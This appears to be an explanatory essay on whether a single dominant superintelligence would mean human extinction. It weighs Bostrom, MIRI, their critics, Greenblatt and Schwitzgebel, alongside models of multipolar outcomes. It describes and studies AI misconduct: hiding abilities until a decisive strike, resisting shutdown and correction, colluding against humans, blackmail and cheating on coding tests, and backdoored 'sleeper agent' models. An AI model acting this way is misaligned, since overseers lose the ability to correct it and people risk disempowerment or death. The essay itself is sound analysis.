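# Does one dominant superintelligence mean human extinction, and would many AI systems or augmented humans avoid it?

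## What it means to be superintelligent relative to humanity

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Since the 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about what would happen to people if someone built one. Some expect it to kill everyone. Others think the danger depends on how many such systems there are, or on how much more capable they are than the people around them. On this view, a world with many AI systems or much cleverer humans might be safe even if a world with one dominant machine would not be. The two camps often use "superintelligence" to make different comparisons, which makes it hard to tell where they disagree.

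In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in almost every area. It would have to be wiser and better at dealing with others, as well as more creative in science. He left open whether it would be conscious and what it would be made of. It could be a computer, a network of computers or a dish of cultured brain tissue. On the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the possibilities also include a genetically modified human. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do tasks that no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at some things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

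In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, adds that a collective does best at work that splits into parallel parts, and that it improves with more members or better organisation. The collective form complicates the idea that having many AI systems would be safer, because ten thousand systems working to one plan may count as one superintelligence even if none of them would alone.

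These definitions compare a machine with the best human, regardless of what other machines exist, so a thousand machines could meet Bostrom's definition at the same time.

### Everyone else as the yardstick

Superintelligence can also be defined relative to humanity as a whole. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, does this in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, starting from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the whole range of human cognitive tasks. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year. This is a much higher standard than outdoing the best mathematician and the best diplomat one at a time.

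In Ngo's contest, the machine competes against humans alone, but real people would also have their own AI systems. Here, a *relative superintelligence* means an entity far more capable than the rest of humanity combined, including the tools and AI systems that humans control. A machine that meets this definition today might not meet it in five years, even if it hasn't changed, because everyone else would have better tools by then.

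Vasco Grilo, a frequent writer on the EA Forum, took the relative view in January 2026. He had reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay against predictions of AI doom, and a reader, Tristan Katz, objected that one superintelligent human would be dangerous too, since that person would want things other people do not. Grilo answered that he would worry about a single human with "much more power than all other humans combined", and likewise about an AI agent with more power than all other AI agents and humans combined. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the dominant party is a machine or a person, and no particular level of ability is alarming in itself.

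Grilo is not worried. He puts the probability of either situation within ten years below 0.001%, a figure he describes as a guess, and he notes that Elon Musk's fortune of $765 billion is about 0.54% of the value of all listed companies. Katz thought Musk a poor comparison because an AI can multiply and improve itself, and that seems right. Musk's wealth indicates how far any one person is from outweighing everyone else, but it is very weak evidence about how far an AI is from doing so. One can still accept Grilo's condition for worry while rejecting his probability estimate.

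### The margin and the human share

People tend to confuse the *margin* with the *human share*. The margin is the capability of the strongest entity divided by the combined capability of all other entities, both human and AI. The human share is the fraction of total capability that humans hold. Proposals to spread AI over many systems are meant to reduce the margin. *Augmentation*, which means raising human cognitive ability by biological means or by joining brains to machines, is meant to increase the human share.

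The hypothetical worlds below use invented units of capability. In these worlds, the AIs act independently of one another and of human control. In the third row, no single person comes near the level of an AI.

| World | Capability units | Margin | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant AI | AI 1,000; all humans 10 | 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 | 1% |
| Ten equal AIs, weak humans | each AI 100; all humans 10 | 100 ÷ 910 = 0.11 | 1% |
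| Ten equal AIs, augmented humans | each AI 100; all humans 1,000 | 100 ÷ 1,900 = 0.05 | 50% |
| One augmented human far above the rest | that human 1,000; all other humans 10 | 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 | 100% |

Splitting the dominant AI into ten cuts the margin roughly nine-hundredfold but leaves the human share at 1%. This eases the fear of domination by a single agent, but not the fear that humans will cease to matter, since each of the ten AIs still has ten times the capability of all humans together. Augmenting all humans raises their share to 50% and barely changes the margin, which is already small. If only one person is augmented and there are no AIs, the human share is 100% but the margin is as large as under the dominant AI, so augmentation has to reach many people to prevent dominance.

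The table depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that no human controls the AIs. If people controlled nine of the ten, those nine would count on humanity's side, and the remaining AI would face 910 units instead of 10, so it would be far from a relative superintelligence. The second is that the ten AIs do not *collude*, that is, cooperate with one another against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. Ten colluding AIs would act as one entity with 1,000 units, which is the case in the table's first row.

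Adding capabilities up is also somewhat artificial, as Grilo himself pointed out. All humans acting in concert would be immensely powerful, but such coordination is unrealistic, and the Earth's 10^30 bacteria acting in concert would arguably beat humanity as it actually behaves. "Combined" can mean what the others could do with perfect coordination or what they would actually manage. A unified agent may defeat rivals whose capabilities sum to more than its own, so a margin just under 1 doesn't guarantee safety.

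### Intelligence and power

Ngo measures superintelligence by performance on cognitive tasks, whereas Grilo measures it by power. Katz defined power as the ability to change the world according to one's preferences, which is the sense that matters for human survival. Grilo had tried measuring power by energy use instead, and found that humans use 19.6 terawatts, about 0.7% of what all organisms use. Humans are a minor species by that measure, but they plainly dominate under Katz's definition, because the organisms they depend on cannot exploit that dependence.

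Intelligence helps an agent get power, but the more intelligent agent is not always the more powerful one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence, argues that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. A state with much less intelligent AI would still be hard to coerce if its missiles could survive a first strike. Barnett and his co-authors use Microsoft as an example of intermediate power, since nobody can simply switch it off but it cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which they can resist control at some times and not at others. Katz expects less warning, because early humans were smarter than other animals for a long time before they suddenly became more powerful than all of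 them.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take the distinction between capability and power much further. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They argue that human power comes from using tools and owes little to raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" stops being a coherent idea once capability is separated from power. The separation is useful, but it does not make superintelligence incoherent. One can define a system by its capability and then ask how much power that capability would bring. The point about tools also does not settle who would end up with more power. People with AI tools would gain power, and so would an AI that designed and ran its own tools.

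An argument for catastrophe must explain how skill at solving problems would lead to control of the world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* raises a similar objection to Bostrom's book, arguing that he uses three different conceptions of intelligence.

### Dominance

*Decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, is the usual name for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. The advantage is relative to the opposition, so, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry observes, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction.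 An AI could end humanity without dominating it if it released a lethal pathogen and then stopped running because nobody was left to maintain the power stations.

States can also hold, or hope to hold, such an advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "strategic monopoly" on power, in which only one state has superintelligence, so its rivals are at its mercy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that this probably wouldn't go as the state intended, because advanced AI systems are likely to have their own goals.

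A holder who fully uses the advantage becomes a *singleton*. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) describes this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The agency need not be an AI. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an uploaded human mind enhanced to superintelligence. The upload would begin as a *whole brain emulation*, a detailed copy of a particular brain running as software. A singleton can also be internally diverse, as a liberal state is.

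A superintelligence need not become a singleton. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) accepts that an AI with a large enough advantage would plausibly use it to form a singleton, but denies that any AI is certain to gain such an advantage.

An outcome is *unipolar* when the dominant agency is a superintelligence. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein contrast this with a *multipolar* outcome, in which several superintelligences shape the future by cooperating or fighting. The outcome stays multipolar only while none of them can subdue the others, and that may not last. *Scenarios and branch points* describes a multipolar world as one where AI agents stall before any gains a decisive advantage, perhaps because of a treaty, and it does not rule out a singleton later.

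Which outcome arrives depends partly on *lead time*, which is how long the second developer or system needs to reach what the first can do now. It also depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. A lead could grow through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a "seed AI" that makes ever smarter versions of itself and reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, distinguishes that older picture of one program rewriting its own code from the form self-improvement takes today, which he thinks will probably not cause an intelligence explosion.

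### What people could lose

What happens to people under a dominant system depends largely on whether it is *aligned*, meaning that pursuing its goals is compatible with human survival and interests, or *misaligned*. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. *Singleton*, a LessWrong entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, notes that one might destroy the civilisation it came to rule.

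Extinction is the most obvious bad outcome. Under *disempowerment*, humans survive but permanently lose influence over what happens to them. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Rule by a few people is a separate outcome, in which some humans keep all the influence and the rest have none. The lone augmented human in the table could bring it about without AI. When Grilo argued that people should worry about concentrated power but not human extinction, another reader, Guy Raveh, replied that extinction was perhaps unlikely but "eternal autocracy" was definitely possible. "Eternal" is less of an exaggeration than it sounds, because Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable, whereas past tyrannies have had neighbours that could invade or outgrow them.

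### Who holds what

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence trained by anything like present methods would have alien goals and would kill every human in pursuing them. The view that a single aligned superintelligence is the safest outcome draws mainly on Bostrom, who argued that a good singleton could end arms races that independent powers cannot. The view also draws on his *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers technologies that would almost certainly devastate an unprepared civilisation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many superintelligences to one because they think humans would be less likely to be disempowered. Barnett and colleagues read Yudkowsky and Soares as supporting efforts to raise human ability. The machine-based way to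 do this relies on the *brain-computer interface*, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both.

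## The case that one dominant superintelligence would end humanity

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combines three claims: the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and systems with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as resources and staying switched on. He concludes that existential catastrophe is the default outcome unless someone first solves the control problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go further and treat extinction as all but certain. *The Problem*, a statement of the same case by their institute, MIRI, puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in.

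The combined argument has five premises:

1. The superintelligence can overpower all opposition.
2. Its makers did not reliably set its goals.
3. Resources and freedom from interference are useful for most goals.
4. Most goals do not require living humans.
5. Nobody can correct a failure afterwards.

The conclusion is that everyone dies, either because the system kills people deliberately or because they cannot survive what it does to the planet. The system's advantage over humanity directly affects whether it could win and whether people could correct it, but does not give it a motive. The motive comes from the claims about goals, resources and the uselessness of humans, which could be just as true of an AI too weak to hurt anyone.

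### The ability to win

MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, and treats this as the least that a superintelligence could do. The scientists would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up in proportion. It expects the system to get around this by planning carefully before each test and by favoring tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-scale equipment. It also expects the system to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. Yudkowsky and Soares think the contest would be about as one-sided as a game between a person and a modern chess program.

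These comparisons are between the AI and people who have no comparable AI. If people controlled enough equally fast systems, the AI would lose its advantage. So the first premise requires an AI that is superintelligent relative to people and the AI systems they control, and being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense doesn't guarantee that. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that rival AIs would help, because they expect the rivals to side with one another.

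### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better. They don't write goals into the system, and when it behaves well on the training tasks, they don't know quite why. MIRI distinguishes *outer alignment*, the problem of picking the right goal, from *inner alignment*, the problem of getting any particular goal into the system at all. It considers inner alignment more basic, because the choice of goal matters only once developers can instill the goal they choose, and they are nowhere near able to do that.

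The main analogy is to evolution. Natural selection favored only the passing on of genes, but it produced people who like sugar and fat, a taste that guided them to nutritious food until people invented junk food. MIRI expects that training will likewise give AI systems stand-ins for what their developers wanted, and that once the systems become much more capable, pursuing those stand-ins will no longer produce what the developers wanted.

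None of this depends on how far an AI surpasses humanity as a whole. Supervision does get harder as AI improves, because human raters cannot judge plans they do not understand. But that difficulty comes from the gap between a system and its raters, so ten equally matched superintelligences would each be just as hard to supervise.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues criticise the analogy between training an AI and evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself. They therefore think training is more like an upbringing. A person raised where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably come to agree. This argument seriously weakens the comparison with evolution, but a narrower worry remains. Training rewards the behaviour that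 developers can observe, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. A child who believes that lending at interest is immoral and a child who has only learned to say so will give the same answers in class.

Observed behaviour should help decide between these possibilities. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, so it is better evidence for human drives than for alien ones. They are right about the examples, but their conclusion is less reassuring than they suggest, because blackmail and fanaticism are bad traits in an agent with power over everyone else, whatever their origin.

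Barnett and colleagues' more serious charge is that nothing could count as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. In November 2025, they pointed out that millions of people used AI every day and rarely, if ever, caught a system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because developers trained the systems to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of trying to poison the office.

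The cookie example leaves out what people already know about coworkers, who share our biology and have a long record of mostly not poisoning people. Superintelligent machines have no such record. Still, the objection is a good reason to doubt such a confident conclusion. If misaligned and well-aligned systems would both behave nicely while they are weak, then nice behaviour is little evidence either way, which justifies staying uncertain but not becoming nearly certain of misalignment.

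Experiments so far support weaker claims. MIRI cites the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" work, in which Anthropic researchers gave an AI secret instructions during training and found that it could keep them secret during evaluations. Because the researchers planted the instructions themselves, the result shows that a hidden aim can survive testing but doesn't show that ordinary training creates one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. This supports the premise that makers cannot reliably set a superintelligence's goals. Hubinger also put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, far from MIRI's 90%.

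### Needing resources but not people

Stockfish, a chess program, captures pieces and restricts its opponent's moves because this helps it win, not because it hates anyone. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with a long-term goal would act against human interference for the same kind of reason. If people switched it off or gave it a new goal, the old goal would be less likely to be achieved. People would also be potential competitors, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals.

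Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources and continued operation can become useful in this way but deny that every capable AI must seek power. Whether an AI does so depends on the system and the constraints it works under. For example, a system whose only goal is to finish a translation by Friday would gain little from acquiring vast resources. MIRI would reply that customers pay for AI that can carry out long and difficult projects, and that a system cannot do this well unless it persists when it meets obstacles. That seems a good reason to expect some persistent systems, but a weaker reason to expect their goals to be unlimited in time and scale.

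An AI's lead over others affects how it would act on its incentive to get resources, though the lead does not create that incentive. A weak AI has reason to trade or do as it's told, while a dominant one can take what it needs. MIRI makes the same point in response to an argument based on Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. People did not go on trading with horses once they had cars, and the law compares trading only with not trading, so it does not cover a partner who would gain more by seizing the other's property.

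Whether an AI needs humans alive depends mostly on whether it has robots to do their work. In the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable avoids killing everyone at first because its data centres would fail without human maintenance. It waits until it has machines to replace the workers. An AI could therefore be strong enough to defeat all opposition and still depend on people for years, though it could presumably force them to work.

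### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it. The size of the AI's lead matters because if other parties can still shut a misaligned system down, its failure is an accident that people can learn from.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line. They expect an intermediate stage in which engineers could fix problems as they appear. Developers made language models far more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any single discovery that solved alignment.

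*More Was Possible*, Collier's review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, traces the disagreement to *fast takeoff*, the idea that AI will jump rapidly from below human ability to far above it. She says the book depends on this idea throughout but covers it in two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not require fast takeoff.

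He is right that however slowly AI improves, there will be some first occasion on which a system could win if it tried, and nobody will have tested that situation before. But this does not show that failure is nearly certain. If progress is gradual, engineers will have studied many systems almost as capable as the one that could win, and they will fail only if those lessons do not carry over. MIRI thinks they won't, because a system that would lose a fight has a strong reason to behave well, just as watching a candidate play a board game reveals little about how they would use real power. This is a serious reason to doubt behavioural tests, but much less clearly a reason to think that every method of checking a system will fail at once.

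The Sable story begins with an invented technique that makes the AI much smarter when its developer runs it on all its chips together, so it gives readers who doubt that one system will suddenly pull ahead no reason to change their minds. Collier also points out that Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien goals in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write it by hand. If his conclusion is the same for hand-written and trained systems, then the book's chapter on how developers grow AI supports the argument less than it appears to.

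### Does dominance entail extinction?

Dominance does not necessarily mean extinction, because a dominant superintelligence might care about people and protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that humanity could in principle build such a system one day. They object to trying this with systems that developers train but do not understand.

Even if the system is assumed to be misaligned, the premises don't entail human extinction. They concern what *most* goals involve, so some goals will be exceptions. A misaligned system might stop trying to acquire more once it had finished some limited project, or it might value human survival slightly while ignoring everything else people care about. The premises would entail extinction only if every goal a misaligned system might have led to everyone's death. Nobody has tried to show this, so the book's title is a forecast rather than a proven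 conclusion.

A forecast can be broken into parts:

**P(extinction through a dominant AI) = P(dominance) × P(misaligned, given dominance) × P(humans die rather than survive powerless, given both)**

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and the figures below are only illustrative.

| Case | Dominance | Misaligned | Humans die | Extinction risk |
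|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Dominance half as likely | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Dominance very likely | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Misalignment very likely | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 11% |
| Death very likely | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 18% |
| All very likely | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Halving any one factor halves the risk, but the smallest factor can increase the risk the most because it has the most room to grow. Here that factor is the chance that humans die, and Yudkowsky and Soares's critics have spent the least time on it.

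To reach 90%, the three factors would have to average about 97%. The comparison is inexact because MIRI's estimate may include extinction by several AIs as well as by one, but it gives a rough idea of how confident one must be in each step to reach such a figure.

The last factor is whether a misaligned takeover leads to extinction or disempowerment. At the starting point, the chance of a dominant and misaligned AI is 20%, made up of 5 points for extinction and 15 for disempowerment. If we accept an argument that AI would spare people, extinction becomes less likely and disempowerment more likely, but the total stays at 20%. This distinction is often unclear in public estimates of "p(doom)", since some people use the term for literal extinction and others include lesser disasters.

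Changing one factor can also change the others. If a policy halved the chance of dominance, but mainly by preventing slow, well-supervised routes to it, the remaining cases would be the hasty ones, and the chance of misalignment given dominance might rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The extinction risk would then fall to 3.75%, rather than the 2.5% expected if the chance of misalignment stayed at 0.4.

### Would people die or survive without power?

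In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate the last factor. Given a takeover by misaligned AI, he guesses a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all living people to die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

Greenblatt's main argument is that even a very faint preference for human survival might be enough for an AI to spare people. An AI that expanded its industry across the Earth would kill everyone by default, but keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control. He thinks it about 85% likely that such a preference would exist, either because training left some trace of concern for people or because others, such as aliens, would reward the AI for sparing them. He gives a 20% chance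 that it wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or because several AIs are racing one another and none can risk slowing down. Some of his remaining extinction risk comes from the takeover itself, since killing people may make it easier for an AI to win.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers the argument that a superintelligence would spare us because doing so would take so little of its resources. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault will not send that to a stranger who asks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the small amount of resources needed would be enough to save us. It does not quite answer Greenblatt's argument, which supposes that the AI has some slight preference for human survival, because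 rich people do spend trivial sums on things they slightly prefer.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer more directly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI's slight preference for preserving people would be mixed up with its other preferences, much as human conservationists might edit parasites out of nature if they could. The AI might keep a version of humanity altered to its own taste, or put digitised brains into a simulation and leave them there. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, but in several of them people, or something descended from them, still exist. If slight caring leads to outcomes like these, it makes disempowerment more likely and extinction less likely. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Greenblatt counts drastic alteration without consent as death.

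Killing everyone is difficult. Scientific American judges that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humans are so numerous and spread out. For similar reasons, Sienicki and Sienicki want arguments for extinction to be separate from arguments for catastrophe and to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. A dominant AI, however, could attack the survivors again at any time, and MIRI thinks that waste heat from its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back rather than wait passively for this, so he thinks the likely outcomes are either relatively few deaths or complete extinction.

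### Other species and conquered peoples

Humans have wiped out many species without hating them. MIRI compares people under a superintelligence to the crabgrass on a construction site, which shows that indifference can be enough to kill. Horses are a more mixed example, because people turned many of them into glue once they became much less useful, but plenty are still alive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that horses survived because some people like them, so their survival shows only what happens to a useless species when the dominant one is fond of it.

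Humans' treatment of other species is an imperfect guide to how a superintelligence would treat humans. AI developers have an advantage that other animals lacked with the first humans, because they can train and test AI systems and decide which ones to keep. But a superintelligence could also be more dangerous to humans than humans have been to other species, because it would not need a living planet with breathable air. That need has limited the damage humans can do without harming themselves.

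Conquest is a closer analogy for the claim about power. Pizarro had only a few hundred Spaniards when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose empire had just been through a civil war. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of many local allies who resented Aztec rule. Neither man commanded more force than everyone else combined, but they won because their opponents were divided. This suggests that an AI might dominate a divided world before it became a relative superintelligence.

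The Spanish conquests give much less support to the claim about extinction. Enormous numbers of people died, many of them from diseases the invaders carried, but the Spanish wanted labour, tribute and converts, so they had a reason to keep people alive. Descendants of the conquered are alive today. An AI that could automate all work would not need tribute, so the analogy supports extinction only if we already accept that the AI has no use for people.

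### A humble superintelligence

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) agrees that superintelligence would carry a significant chance of human extinction, but he doesn't agree that extinction is nearly certain. One of his reasons is that superintelligent AI might itself be a worthy descendant of humanity. That might make extinction less bad, but it isn't a reason to think extinction is less likely.

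Schwitzgebel's other reason is that a superintelligence could be designed to be *humble*, *cautious* and *multilateral*. A humble one would take seriously the chance that those who disagree with it are right. A cautious one would take a small step and wait to see how others react before taking another. A multilateral one would seek the approval of humans and other AI systems before acting, without manipulating them. Schwitzgebel is concerned about agents who simply do whatever they calculate to be best. If any one of them can carry out a drastic act alone, it can happen even when 99% of them think it is a mistake.

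An AI with these traits would not need perfect goals. If it really waited for approval, people could object to its mistakes in time, and the premise that nobody can correct a failure would be false. But Schwitzgebel says little about how to instil these traits, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers can reliably instil any. They think willingness to accept correction is especially hard to preserve, because a system that is good at steering towards its goals would have to let others change its course. A system might also act humbly during training only because its trainers reward humble behaviour.

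Schwitzgebel also suggests a Daoist superintelligence that views people much as a nature lover views wild animals, and lets them be. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that this attitude could lead the superintelligence to preserve "natural beauty" against people's wishes, or to manage them invisibly. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

A dominant AI would also have no equals to consult, so multilaterality would depend on its own restraint. In a world with several superintelligences, one that stopped consulting the others might meet resistance from them. Schwitzgebel thinks a dominant AI could stay humble by imagining another superintelligence that disagreed with it, as a philosophy professor talking to undergraduates can imagine an expert opponent, but nobody could stop it if it gave up the habit.

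## The case that one aligned superintelligence is safer than many

Bostrom sees some advantage in a dominant AI having no equals, because equals race one another and do things that all of them would rather nobody did. If developers can align one superintelligence, people might be safer under it than in a world with many, even if each of those did what its owner wanted.

### What a single agency could stop

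Bostrom thinks any singleton could solve global coordination problems. In such a problem, each party does what makes sense for itself and the result is worse for everyone. Two states may both prefer a world without some new weapon, but each builds it because it can't be sure the other won't. The race is expensive even if no war follows. A singleton would have authority over both states, so it could forbid the weapon, check that neither was building it and punish a state that cheated. Without a singleton, the two states could sign a treaty, but no higher authority could enforce it.

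In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes, Bostrom warns that competition might also erode what people value. If companies could copy digital workers as cheaply as software, they would keep making copies until one more earned barely more than it cost to run, and human wages would fall too. People who own land or shares could still be rich, but everyone else would depend on them. Digital workers that spent time on friendship or music would lose out to those that didn't. Bostrom compares the possible result to a Disneyland without children, because the economy might eventually produce wonders with no conscious being left to enjoy them.

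A singleton could prevent this by changing which agents prosper, for instance by taxing those that give up everything else for growth. A state that tried this alone would fall behind its rivals.

This argument assumes that competition selects against the things we care about, but it may only select for patience. An agent that loves music could gather resources as ruthlessly as anyone and enjoy the music once the competition ended. But if no power ever wins and no agreement holds, the competition may never end, and then the agent would behave just like one that cares only about growth.

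Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. He thinks a singleton of some kind will probably form eventually, because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence, because the most important step, giving a world body authority over the great powers, has not yet happened. The United Nations cannot overrule a great power on a matter of vital interest.

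### Technologies that must be stopped everywhere

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a more urgent reason for concentration. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

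His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. One extortionist, or one person curious to see what would happen, could then have destroyed any city.

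The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states.
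3. Many actors pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which includes catastrophes well short of extinction.

Making people less destructive would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to cause a disaster with a future technology. Halving their number prevents a disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere within five orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, halving covers log₁₀(2) ÷ 5, or about 6%, of that range.

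That leaves stopping people before they act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. But surveillance within each state would not be enough, because a single state that refused to take part could shelter the person who releases a pandemic. States might also be the danger, if some new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. So the world would need strong global governance as well as preventive policing. Bostrom says that, in theory, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

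An aligned superintelligence with no rivals could do both jobs, whereas having many superintelligences would give more actors the means of mass destruction. Bostrom thinks that waiting for the danger to become obvious and then agreeing on a response is a poor alternative. The Cold War superpowers knew they could destroy each other and could have saved over ten trillion dollars by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

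This is a strong argument for being able to stop certain acts everywhere, but a much weaker one for a ruler of everything. As Bostrom notes, the power his argument calls for need only cover acts that a very large majority condemns and disputes that could devastate civilisation. A treaty organisation could hold that power without being superintelligent, if states created it in time. Bostrom also treats the hypothesis as an open question and doesn't say whether protection would be worth the risk of oppression.

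### One attempt, and a prize for finishing first

When a state ruins itself, some of its people can leave, useful discoveries arrive from abroad, and reformers can copy more successful neighbours. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would have no such outside remedies. A good one might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger of stagnation, but someone would have to get the singleton right on the only attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares treat having only one attempt as a reason not to build superintelligence with present methods, whereas a supporter of concentration has to accept it in order to end the other dangers.

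The view also gives everyone a strong reason to build superintelligence first, because the first one would settle the future. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn the United States against racing China to build it. They identify three dangers: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI.

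War could start because AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal. Each side might think it would win, or fear that the other was about to pull ahead for good. States with that fear have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that either side would attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

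Safety work takes time, so a race to build superintelligence raises the risk of losing control of it. A race leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety. Rivals are more tempted to cut corners when losing would be worse.

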